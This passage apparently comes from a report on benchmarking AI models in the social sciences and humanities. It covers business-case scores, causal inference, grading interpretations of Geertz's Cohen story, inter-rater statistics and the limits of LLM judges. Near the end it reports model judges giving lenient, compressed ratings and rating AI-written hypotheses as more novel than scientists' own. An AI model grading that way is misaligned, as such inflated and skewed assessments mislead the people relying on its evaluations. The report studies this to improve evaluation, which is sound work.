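| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |
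| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |

An answer that misses one of 14 points still earns 93 percent, so a model can have a high average score even when half its answers are incomplete. Neither the average score nor the share of complete answers is obviously the right measure. Few teachers would fail a student over one omission, but 93 percent is far too high if the omitted point is that the plan is illegal.

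The average share of points by discipline ranged from 80.1 percent in marketing and sales to 95.0 percent in business and government relations. The share of complete answers varied much more, from 25.8 percent in operations and service management to 82.5 percent in decision analysis. The economics score rose by 31.7 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, more than the score for the benchmark as a whole.

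These averages are less informative than they look. Discipline alone explains only 3.6 percent of the variation in question scores, whereas the case a question came from explains about 22 percent. A different selection of marketing cases could easily give marketing a different score.

Fable 5 is a much larger model than Sonnet 4.6, yet the benchmark can't distinguish their performance. Patel and colleagues suggest that its developer's emphasis on software engineering may not have helped with business analysis. Alternatively, the points that models still miss may depend on what a particular instructor happened to mention. Taking the best of three models' answers to each question raises the score to 92.8 percent, so the models often miss different points.

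Publishers restrict access to the cases, and Patel and colleagues found no copies in several large public training datasets, though developers' private datasets may contain some. Models scored 85.9 percent on finance questions about real companies and 70.9 percent on fictional ones, perhaps because their training data covered the real companies in other sources. Only ten assignments received both automated and human scores, and the correlation between the two was moderate, at 0.54.

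### Causes without an experiment

Social scientists often can't run experiments. They can't assign children to rich or poor families, for example, or countries to democracy or dictatorship. They have to work out causes from data about what people did without the researchers' intervention, which is called causal inference from observational data.

The earlier question about school uniforms shows the main difficulty. Here are invented figures for pupils who attend regularly.

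| | Schools with uniforms | Schools without uniforms |
|---|---|---|
| Richer families | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Poorer families | 140 of 200 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
| All pupils | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

Uniform schools have a 12-point lead in attendance overall, but no lead among pupils from similar families. Family income is a confounder because it affects both which school a child goes to and how often the child attends. Comparing pupils with similar family incomes removes the false effect if researchers recorded income and no other confounder remains. The strict head teacher from the earlier example could be another confounder.

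Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose uniforms improved attendance by making pupils feel that they belonged. Comparing only pupils with an equal sense of belonging would then hide most of the benefit. Researchers need knowledge of schools, as well as the data, to judge whether a variable is a confounder or part of the effect.

Another approach is to compare schools that change their policy with schools that don't. If attendance rises from 74 to 79 percent in schools that introduce uniforms and from 75 to 78 percent in those that don't, the estimated effect is 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that attendance would have risen equally in both groups without the uniforms, which fails if the first group also hired strict head teachers that year.

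The tests described above hardly measure causal reasoning. BenCSSmark covers measurement, which comes before questions about causes. Of the 39 papers in Vivalt's initial set, 37 used random assignment, so the study design had already dealt with confounding. The other two used difference-in-differences to study school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food aid. Even for those, a model could forecast the result correctly without judging whether the method was sound. REPRO-Bench would give full marks to a study that ignored family income, as long as its code produced the published 12 points. Some business cases may well require causal reasoning, but BusinessCaseBench's scores by discipline don't isolate it.

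A program could grade much of this. A benchmark maker could generate data with a known effect, as OpenAI did for genetics in *GeneBench-Pro*, and ask for an estimate. A second version could leave out family income, so the correct answer would be that the data can't settle the question. For a more realistic test, the maker could choose a policy that researchers have studied both with and without random assignment, give the model only the observational data, and compare its estimate with the experimental one.

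### Better models, and answers that expire

Chatelain and colleagues argue that social science tests would improve models generally, because they require attention to context and to categories that change. The best evidence so far supports a narrower claim, that training on social science data helps a model predict the results of other social science studies. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies absent from the training data, their strongest model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36 percent more closely. It is still unknown whether such training also makes models better at history or at giving advice.

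Forecasts could help a research team with money for one experiment choose which of twenty messages to test. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results a model can already predict. One reason to run them is to find the cases where the forecast is wrong. A model that helps choose messages to encourage vaccination could also be misused to find the one most likely to discourage it.

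A larger worry is that people will treat a good score on a narrow test as evidence of competence in a whole discipline. A model could label every tweet in BenCSSmark correctly without being able to explain why abuse of politicians rises before elections. It could forecast the results of hundreds of survey experiments without being able to interview anyone or design a study.

The benchmarks are also limited by country and language. BenCSSmark is entirely French and BusinessCaseBench entirely English. HSSBench has six languages, but most of its experts were Chinese, and translating a question doesn't change which society it is about. Chatelain and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective API, a widely used detector of online abuse, rates German texts as more toxic than comparable English ones. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action across 125 countries?*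 notes that models usually predict opinions best in richer, Western and English-speaking countries. Some findings do hold across countries, and Zhu and colleagues point to four prominent experiments on foreign policy whose effects had the same direction in several. But a benchmark built in one country can't show whether a finding holds in another, so it has to be tested in each new country.

Answers in the social sciences can also go out of date. The gas in the physics question will have the same pressure in fifty years, but a message that persuaded Americans to get vaccinated in 2021 may annoy them now. Every question therefore needs a date and a place, and a model that gives the right answer for another decade should be marked wrong. Forecasting tests are easier to keep current than exams because economists register new experiments all the time. The results of these experiments reflect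 society as it is now, and no model has been trained on them.

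## Why is interpretive reasoning hard to grade?

Researchers can check a forecast of an experiment against the result. In history, anthropology and much of sociology, they often ask instead what someone meant by an action or what a text meant to its readers. Humanity's Last Exam bans such questions, and few other benchmarks include them. Scholars have argued for more than a century about how to tell a good interpretation from a bad one, and their arguments explain much of why interpretations are hard to grade.

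### What an interpretation claims

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined action as behaviour that has a meaning for the person who does it. His *Definition of Sociology* gives the example of a man chopping wood. Anyone watching can see what he is doing, but explaining why he does it takes more than watching, because he may be earning a wage, stocking up on firewood, enjoying himself or working off his anger.

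Weber calls even a very clear account of someone's motives only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis". People hide motives from themselves, two people may do the same thing for opposite reasons, and one person may have conflicting motives whose strength nobody can measure. He therefore wanted to check interpretations against events. Gresham's law predicts that people will hoard or export undervalued coins, and records of which coins disappeared from circulation can confirm it. The historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea shaped later Western culture is harder to check. The best available check is how the Persians behaved where they won, such as in Egypt, and Weber thought it only partly satisfactory.

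In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys quickly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the wink, and he may have practised it at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. "He contracted his eyelid" is a thin description. A thick description adds what he was doing by contracting it, such as rehearsing a parody of a friend's wink. A grader can easily check the thin description against an answer key, but has to know what winking means among these boys to judge the thick one.

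Suppose someone doubts that the second boy winked. We might point to the friend's grin, but the doubter may read the grin differently too. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that this problem has no final solution, because we can defend a reading only with other readings. We also understand the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle. Taylor contrasts such readings with the ideal of "brute data", which nobody can challenge by offering another reading.

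Taylor accepts that some disagreements will outlast all the evidence, and that one side may then be justified in telling the other that its intuitions are at fault. That may well be true, but it would be a bad instruction for a grader, who could use it to reject any answer.

The grader's own standpoint also affects how they read a text. Gadamer (1960), in *Truth and Method*, describes a reader who starts with expectations about a text and keeps revising them. The reader's "horizon" is everything visible from where the reader stands, and understanding an old text means merging that horizon with the text's own. Each age therefore understands a text in its own way, and the meaning goes beyond what the author intended. Gadamer still rules out some readings. He warns against "arbitrary fancies" and expects readers to go by the language of the author's time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's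 *Hans-Georg Gadamer* describes him as rejecting relativism. But if he is right, an answer key to an interpretive question records how particular people read the text at a particular time.

### One arrest, four answers

Geertz's field notes contain a story that would make a good benchmark item. In 1912, as the French army was taking control of the Moroccan highlands, robbers from a rebel tribe attacked the shop of a trader called Cohen, killed two visitors and stole his goods. By custom, Cohen could claim several times the value of the goods, with help from a sheikh bound to him by a trade pact, but the French had banned such pacts. The local commandant, Captain Dumari, couldn't officially approve the plan but told Cohen he could go at his own risk. Cohen and the sheikh's men seized the tribe's flocks, negotiated, and settled on 500 sheep. When Cohen drove them home, the French couldn't believe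 his account. They accused him of spying for the rebels, jailed him and took the sheep, which they kept even after they released him.

The question is why the French jailed Cohen and took his sheep. Here are four invented answers.

| Label | Answer | Support in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | A man who came back alive from rebel country with 500 sheep looked to them like a spy. | They didn't believe him and accused him of spying |
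| Show of authority | The French knew what Cohen had done and punished him to show who was in charge. | They had banned the pacts, and they kept the sheep after freeing him |
| No warning | The French jailed Cohen because they did not know about his plan to collect damages. | None, because he had asked the captain first |
| Clash of cultures | The arrest reflected deep tensions between cultures at a time of rapid change. | Nothing in the story could count against it |

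The explanations "misunderstanding" and "show of authority" conflict, since the French either believed Cohen or didn't. Geertz offers a version of each, first blaming a "confusion of tongues" between Jewish, Berber and French ways of seeing the affair, and later writing that the French were anxious to make clear who was now in charge. He doesn't treat these as rivals, and different officers may have had different motives. But a historian could defend either explanation from the story.

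A grader should accept both of those answers, reject "no warning" and give "clash of cultures" very little. To see what simple scoring methods would do, suppose the answer key is "The French jailed Cohen because they did not believe his story about the sheep." Suppose too that six of ten historians accept only "misunderstanding" as an explanation and four accept only "show of authority", but all ten agree that "clash of cultures" is true. A word-overlap score can be computed as

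2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the key).

"No warning" has 15 words, the key has 14, and they share ten, so the score is 20/29, or 0.69.

| Answer | Marked against the key | Votes for best answer | Votes for "acceptable" | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Right | 6 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Show of authority | Wrong | 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| No warning | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
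| Clash of cultures | Wrong | 0 | 10 | 0.07 |

"Show of authority" and "no warning" get the same mark under the answer key, although only one of them contradicts the story. The vote for the best answer measures which reading is more popular among these ten historians, and another ten might have split the other way. Asking them which answers are acceptable is worse, because "clash of cultures" wins by being too vague for any of them to reject.

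Word overlap does worst, ranking the one false answer first because that answer copies most of the key's words but changes the point. "Misunderstanding" reaches the same conclusion as the key but comes last, because "sheep" is the only word they share. These example answers exaggerate the fault, but any score that only counts matching words has it to some degree.

### Several good answers, but not any answer

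Cohen's case has at least two good answers. A student might also argue that the garrison simply wanted 500 sheep. That answer deserves some credit because the French did keep them, but it would earn none under a rubric written around misunderstanding and authority. An examiner reading the essay can notice that the argument fits the evidence, whereas a benchmark maker has to anticipate it or write a rubric that leaves room for it.

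The opposite mistake is to accept every answer because several are good. Geertz rejects the idea that interpreters may as well follow their feelings without restraint because complete objectivity is impossible. He quotes the economist Robert Solow, who compared this to doing surgery in a sewer because no operating theatre is perfectly sterile.

People who accept the same facts can also disagree because a concept is disputed. For example, a plumber who left school at 16 might own her business, employ two apprentices and earn more than a university lecturer. She ranks above the lecturer if class depends on income or on employing people, but below if it depends on education. A question can supply a definition, as suggested earlier for "populism", but then it no longer tests whether the model can choose a suitable definition and defend it.

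Waiting for experts to agree on an answer may not make interpretive questions easier to grade. Geertz counts eleven definitions of "culture" in about 27 pages of one introduction to anthropology. He calls anthropologists' claims "essentially contestable," a phrase from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, and thinks the discipline advances more by refining its debates than by reaching consensus. A benchmark that required 90 percent agreement among experts, as LifeSciBench does, would therefore exclude many of anthropology's central questions.

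### Words that don't travel, and people who change

Meaning also depends on language and period. Cohen called the payment he wanted his *'ar*. In the story it amounts to damages, but Geertz notes that another scholar defined the word as "a conditional curse". Translating it as "damages" makes the claim sound like a lawsuit, while "curse" makes it sound like magic. Gadamer argues that every translator faces such choices, because bringing out one feature of a text means playing down others. A grader with only the English version could mark down an answer that correctly explains what the claim meant to a Berber sheikh.

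Some categories change the people they describe, and those changes can then alter the categories (Hacking, 2007, *Kinds of People*). In *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, Hacking calls this the "looping effect" and describes the people classified as "moving targets".

Suppose diagnoses of a psychological condition triple in twenty years. More people may have it, or doctors may be looking harder. People who hear about the diagnosis may also start to understand their troubles through it and behave differently, which would be a looping effect. Grading against the answer "the condition became more common" means assuming that the diagnosis picked out the same kind of person throughout. Putting a date on the question isn't enough to fix this, because the question compares two dates. How common such loops are is an empirical matter, and they presumably matter little for a diagnosis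 like a broken wrist.

Taylor argues more broadly that how people define themselves partly makes them what they are. In his example, Puritans and Catholics of the Reformation could describe each other only as idolaters and heretics. Later scholars could describe both as having different attitudes to the sacred, but that general idea came partly from studying the Reformation. He concludes that exact prediction of human affairs is impossible. The forecasts of economics experiments described earlier don't contradict him, since they were far from exact and looked only a short way ahead, but they suggest that useful prediction is possible while people's concepts stay fairly stable.

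### Good prose, thin argument

A physics answer with elegant prose and the wrong pressure is still wrong. An interpretation comes only in prose, so graders can easily mistake the quality of the writing for the quality of the thought. Compare two invented remarks on Cohen's arrest:

- "Cohen's flock had crossed a border between moral worlds, and the empire heard only bleating."
- "They kept the sheep after they let him go. If they had only thought he was a spy, you'd expect them to give the sheep back."

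The second is clumsy, but it contains a fact and an inference that a critic could dispute, for example by arguing that armies may seldom return what they seize. In the first, a critic could dispute only the style. Geertz warns that tight coherence and confident argument don't show that an interpretation is right, since a swindler's story can have both.

Language models make interpretive reasoning even harder to grade because they can write polished prose about a source they have misread. A teacher might once have taken such prose as a sign that a student had spent time with the sources.

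### The case for grading in context

In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue that cultural tasks don't fit the usual benchmark assumption that good answers converge on one solution. The group, which includes literary scholars, artists and computer scientists, gives three reasons. Meaning arises only in context (situatedness). Several valid readings can coexist (plurality). Readings also conflict, and a poem with all its ambiguity removed would lose much of its interest.

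Interpretive reasoning is hard to grade because the verdict depends on the assumptions behind the reading. For example, people can argue about whether Andy Warhol's soup cans criticise consumerism or celebrate it. A good evaluation would therefore specify whose perspective it uses and grade answers by whether they are appropriate within it.

They propose three changes to benchmarks. Testing should take place over several exchanges, because a single prompt doesn't show how an interpretation develops. It should include people and measure what they and the model produce together. It should measure an answer's cultural context as well as the answer itself. They find partial examples in existing work, including one benchmark with more than 10,000 human annotations about cultural expectations and another that compares Chinese and American norms for AI-generated videos.

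To apply the first and third proposals to Cohen, a grader might ask the model to explain the arrest as a French officer would have seen it, and then as the sheikh would have. Once the model has settled on a reading, the grader would reveal that the French kept the sheep and ask whether this changes anything. A model that can only repeat a stored account would probably struggle, while one that reasons from the evidence could revise its reading or explain why it needn't. This would test interpretation better than a single essay, but it would take longer, and laboratories would find it harder to compare results if every conversation went differently.

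The argument is less convincing where Kommers and colleagues treat all cultural work alike. Their examples include composing a song, cooking a meal and talking with a friend, none of which has to be true. An explanation of Cohen's arrest has to be true, because the French officers either believed him or didn't, even if nobody can now find out which. Kommers and colleagues also argue that a definitive interpretation is computationally infeasible, because a reader's background and a text can combine in too many ways. But a grader can see that "no warning" contradicts the story without searching every possible reading.

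*Computational Hermeneutics* sets out principles but doesn't test them on any model. It gives good reasons to doubt that a single score could sum up a model's cultural ability, but it is much less help to someone who has to mark forty essays on the same source.

### How far evidence can settle it

Other philosophers think the hermeneutic circle is less serious than it sounds. Mantzavinos, in *What Kind of Problem is the Hermeneutic Circle?*, argues that it involves neither circular reasoning nor circular definition. In his view, the movement between part and whole is how a mind makes sense of difficult language, and psychologists can study it as they study reading or a chess master's ability to spot a good move. It arises when a reader is forming an interpretation, which is a separate step from testing it.

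In *Hermeneutik als rationale Methodenlehre der Interpretation* (2019), Mantzavinos maintains that readers can objectively test interpretations of texts with evidence and argument. One way is to ask what we should expect to find if a reading were true, and then look for it. This requires background assumptions, which people may dispute, but Mantzavinos cites the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller, who showed that astronomers also have trouble separating facts from background knowledge.

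Cohen's arrest shows how well this works and where it stops working. Suppose a historian starts by giving even odds to "misunderstanding" and "show of authority", and considers two clues separately. Her estimates of how likely each clue would be under each reading are invented.

| Clue | If it was a misunderstanding | If it was a show of authority |
|---|---|---|
| The French kept the sheep | 50% | 90% |
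| They accused Cohen of spying | 80% | 30% |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.40 for misunderstanding and 0.27 for show of authority, so she should put the chance of a show of authority at 0.27 / 0.67, or 40 percent. Another historian agrees with everything except the 30 percent, which he raises to 60 percent because he thinks the spying charge was a convenient pretext. His chance of a show of authority is then 57 percent, so he defends the opposite conclusion.

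The two historians differ over how French officers tended to behave in 1912, but neither has ignored the evidence or reasoned badly. Both would reject "no warning", and army records might narrow their remaining disagreement. The case supports Mantzavinos's claim that interpretations can be checked against evidence, but also Taylor's point that the evidence may not be enough to settle on one interpretation.

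Much of an interpretive essay is therefore open to the same kind of marking as other work.

| Part of the essay | What a grader can check | In Cohen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Whether the words are in the source and mean the same in context | Dumari's permission was spoken and unofficial |
| Dating | Whether the essay keeps periods apart | The events date from 1912, but Geertz heard the story in 1968 |
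| Consistency | Whether the parts of the argument can all be true | The same officer can't both believe Cohen and think him a liar |
| Counter-evidence | Whether the essay deals with the facts that fit it worst | "Misunderstanding" has to explain why the French kept the sheep |

Geertz stresses how uncertain interpretation is, but even he sees no reason in principle why an account of a culture should be harder to judge by explicit standards than a biological observation. He thinks anthropologists mostly lack the terms to do it.

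These checks can't determine the whole mark. An essay could quote accurately and get every date right without having an idea worth defending. A grader who only added up points could also give a high mark to a wrong conclusion, as with LifeSciBench's Alzheimer's question.

Taylor suggests a further test that would be harder to pass by just meeting a list of criteria. He argues that the better of two positions is the one from which a person can make sense of both, when the other doesn't allow this. A grader could ask a model that defends "misunderstanding" to explain why a careful historian might see a show of authority, and which facts would change its conclusion. If two essays with opposite conclusions both do this well, a benchmark can give them the same high mark.

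## Can interpretive answers be graded reliably?

A benchmark can give two opposing essays the same high mark only if its graders recognise a good essay whichever side it takes. The usual way to check graders is to have several of them mark the same answers separately and compare the marks.

### Agreement between coders

The share of marks on which graders agree is a poor measure by itself, because two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

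α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the marks had nothing to do with the answers. Alpha is 1 when the graders agree perfectly, 0 when their agreement is at chance level, and negative when they disagree more than they would by chance.

Suppose two historians judge whether each of ten essays is acceptable. Both accept five, both reject three, and they disagree on two, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 2/10, or 0.20. Their 20 verdicts include 12 acceptances and 8 rejections. Two verdicts drawn at random from the 20 would differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19) = 0.505. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.505, or 0.60. Researchers customarily want an alpha of at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and accept 0.67 for tentative ones, so these historians miss both thresholds despite agreeing on 80 percent of the essays.

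Alpha also depends on how varied the marks are. If the historians had both accepted eight essays and split on the other two, they would have agreed just as often, but alpha would be −0.06. This makes agreement harder to measure for strong models, whose answers mostly get high marks. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated a model's summaries of legal reasoning from 1 to 5 and nearly always came within a point of each other. The paper warns that Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two graders, is unstable when most items get the same rating. It also reports another statistic, which never fell below 0.93. These results are good evidence that both annotators liked the summaries, but weaker evidence that they could tell good summaries from bad ones.

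For numerical marks, Krippendorff's alpha can weight each disagreement by the squared difference between the marks, as the software article *krippendorffsalpha* shows, so a 7 against an 8 counts much less than a 1 against an 8. Allowing for near misses probably explains why two items in *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* had similar alphas despite very different rates of agreement. Coders agreed on how many results bore on the main hypothesis in only 46 percent of theses, with an alpha of 0.68, and on whether a thesis reported an effect size in 83 percent, with an alpha of 0.66.

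The coders disagreed about effect sizes mainly because the instructions didn't make clear whether a correlation counts as one. Another sentence in the instructions would probably fix that, but no added instruction would settle why the French jailed Cohen. Low alpha can therefore mean bad instructions or real ambiguity, and the number alone doesn't show which. To find out, the benchmark maker has to read the cases on which coders disagreed, rewrite the instructions and try again with new coders.

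Even then, a rise in alpha isn't always an improvement. Historians told to "treat the reason officials gave as the real one" would agree about Cohen, but only because they would have to ignore the sheep.

Alpha also doesn't separate systematic bias from random error, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. If one grader is always two points stricter than another, they rank the answers identically and a simple adjustment removes the difference, but erratic grading is much harder to correct.

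### Scoring against a spread of opinion

If the disagreement is real, a benchmark can keep it and ask the model to predict it. Suppose experts split 60 to 40 between two readings. One model gives the readings probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and another gives 99 and 1. Both favour the majority reading, so an answer key would mark them the same. Cross-entropy does not. It is

H = −Σ p ln q

where p is the share of experts who hold a reading and q is the probability the model gives it. Lower is better.

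| Model's prediction | Favours the majority reading | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 99 / 1 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 40 / 60 | No | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The overconfident model does worst, even though the model in the last row has the majority wrong.

One drawback of cross-entropy is that a model's average depends partly on how much the experts disagreed. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 here but would score 0 if the experts were unanimous. A model also gets an infinite penalty if it gives zero probability to a reading that one expert holds.

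*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task that dropped cross-entropy, which earlier rounds had used. For categories, the task uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between each category's predicted and actual shares, so a perfect prediction always scores 0. For ratings on a scale, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rated a remark 6 for sarcasm, predicting 5 gives a smaller error than predicting 1.

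In the largest of the four datasets, people judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit were ironic. The best system's estimates of the share of people who saw irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average (a Manhattan distance of 0.422). Always predicting the most common split was off by 26 points, so the improvement was modest.

Some of that error was unavoidable, because only about five people judged each reply. If 60 percent of all readers would find a reply ironic, a model that predicted exactly 60 percent would miss the split among five readers by 17 points on average. Panels of experts are usually small too, and a 6–4 split among ten historians is compatible with support from about 31 to 83 percent of the profession.

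Leonardelli and colleagues also had systems predict each person's answer. On the irony data, the best system got 28.9 percent wrong, against 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer. The gain was much larger on a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the best error rate was 12.4 percent, against 34.5 percent for the simple guess. The same four people labelled every item in that dataset and explained their labels. Everyone in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the result shows that a system can learn the habits of people it has already seen, but doesn't show whether it can predict how a new reader would respond.

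The main objection is that a model can match the split among historians without giving a good reading. A model that assigns 60 percent to "misunderstanding" and 40 percent to "show of authority" has predicted a vote, and it could do that without knowing that the French kept the sheep. A historian who found a letter that settled the matter would score badly until the other historians had read it. The method also needs a fixed list of readings, so it can't reward a new one. It suits questions about irony or offence much better, where the aim is often to find out how people take a remark.

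### Rubrics

Graders can apply the same rubric without favouring the same conclusion. They can agree that an essay quotes accurately and addresses the facts that don't fit its argument, even if they disagree about whether its conclusion is right.

Graders agree most easily when each criterion needs only a yes or no. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used such criteria for open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two reviewers each made 200 judgements and agreed on 94.5 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.82.

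Graders agree less when a criterion concerns the argument itself. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human graders of economics answers had an alpha of 0.68 on a formal criterion, 0.30 on coherence and 0.17 on argumentation. Their alpha for the total score was 0.65, which looks nearly acceptable. A benchmark that published only the total's alpha would hide how little the graders agreed about the arguments.

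Averaging several graders helps if their errors are independent. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean essays, one reader's marks for organisation had a reliability of 0.62, and the average of three readers' marks had a reliability of 0.83, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Agreement about creativity and natural phrasing stayed low even after averaging. If a single grader's reliability is 0.5, reaching 0.9 takes nine graders, and few benchmark budgets could cover that for every answer.

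Averaging doesn't help when graders apply different rules. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, show this with essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers out of 10, using the official regulation and a model answer. The regulation combines two judgements, whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is. Alpha was 0.36 overall, but this figure hides a sharp divide between the questions:

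| Answers | Examiners' alpha | Alpha for three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers to two of the questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five answers to the other question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The disagreement came from three answers about a company director's authority. They reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the code that decides the case, and the regulation doesn't specify how to mark such an answer. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and gave marks of 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. The first answer's marks of 1, 7 and 8 average 5.3, which none of the examiners thought it deserved.

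This looks like the clearest case of low alpha caused by instructions that don't say how to mark an answer that omits the decisive authority. The Bar Council could fix it by deciding how many marks to deduct. But the examiners may also disagree about whether a legal argument without that authority is any good, and a new rule would make their marks consistent without resolving that disagreement.

The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on only 15 answers. The 95 percent interval for the examiners' overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also chose not to have the examiners discuss practice answers beforehand, though doing so might have exposed the problem early.

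### Blind comparison by experts

A grader who compares two answers doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. The organiser removes the names and shows the answers side by side, and the grader picks the better one. With enough comparisons, a program can turn the wins and losses into a ranking.

The choice of graders strongly affects both how much they agree and which text they prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had people compare passages that imitated well-known authors. Among 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing, agreement (kappa) was 0.58 on fidelity to the author's style and 0.41 on writing quality. Among 516 general readers it was 0.10 and 0.08, close to chance. When the models had only been prompted, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, but the general readers thought the AI passages were better written.

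The trained readers' preference could also change. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of comparisons with prompted models. After the researchers trained the models further on the authors' complete works, experts preferred the AI passage 62 percent of the time.

These studies are about literary prose, where style is much of what graders are supposed to judge, but in an essay on Cohen's arrest, style can distract from a weak argument. A grader may also just choose the essay they agree with. One precaution would be to compare essays that reach the same conclusion, so the grader has to choose the better argument for it. A comparison only ranks the essays, and both may be bad, so the organiser still needs a rubric or a human essay of known quality to set a standard.

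### Model judges

A model judge can apply a rubric to thousands of answers at little cost, and it does this fairly well when the rubric is explicit. On the Brazilian exam questions, one model judge's kappa with the two human reviewers was 0.69 and 0.64, a little below the reviewers' agreement with each other, and most of its errors were grades that were too lenient. On the ten uncontroversial Thai answers, the three models were as consistent as the examiners.

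None of the 26 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested marked the three disputed Thai answers as the strict examiner did, and 22 came close to the two more generous examiners. The models had mostly converged on one side of a disagreement, so their higher overall alpha (0.77, against 0.36 for the human examiners) doesn't show that they were far more reliable.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that benchmark makers reinforce this tendency when they choose the judge that agrees best with a human panel, since a model with the minority view would not be chosen. That selection doesn't explain why models leaned the same way before anyone chose between them. Also, the minority here is one examiner who marked three answers and may have been too harsh.

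*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, suggests that the convergence isn't limited to Thai law. Scientists and models assessed the points that reviewers had made about papers in Nature-family journals. Agreement on whether a point was significant was 0.44 between two scientists, 0.43 to 0.55 between a model and a scientist, and 0.83 to 0.88 between two models. One model therefore agrees with a scientist about as well as another scientist does, but a panel of three models provides much less than three independent opinions. The averaging formula above would greatly overstate the panel's reliability.

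Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM judge on interpretive answers in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* Five models wrote one sentence about what the speaker meant by each remark in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the sentences, and trained people rated 60 of them.

| Remark | Model's reading | Average human rating, out of 5 | Judge's "faithfulness" rating, out of 5 |
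|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker describes long experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |

The judge penalised the first reading for adding something the speaker hadn't said. But the whole task is to add what the speaker meant, just as a description of a wink has to include its meaning as well as the eyelid's movement. The judge's coherence score did not help assess individual sentences, because 59 of the 60 got full marks.

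Han and colleagues conclude that such judges are better at eliminating weak models than at replacing people. This is sensible, but their evidence is thin. The judge and the human raters ranked the same two of the five models lowest, but a random ranking would do that one time in ten. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, an easy fault to spot. The judge is also now an old model.

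### Thousands of scientists as graders

The largest comparison of model judges with experts is about scientific hypotheses. Like interpretations, new hypotheses take expertise to judge and have no answer key. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle behind each preprint and had 26 models propose hypotheses about it. Then they sent five of the proposals to the preprint's authors, who rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

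Three model judges from 2025 rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability on the same scale. None of their ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, so they explained at most about 12 percent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, but the judges rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Encouraging a judge to use extreme scores barely increased the spread of its ratings.

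No judge could have reached a correlation of 1, because one scientist's rating partly reflects personal taste. If single ratings had a reliability of 0.5, roughly what Han and colleagues found for their raters, even a perfect judge would reach only √0.5, or 0.71. The result of 0.35 is about half that, which is still poor.

The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no expert evidence for such a gap, so a benchmark that used this judge to compare models with people could easily rank them in the wrong order.

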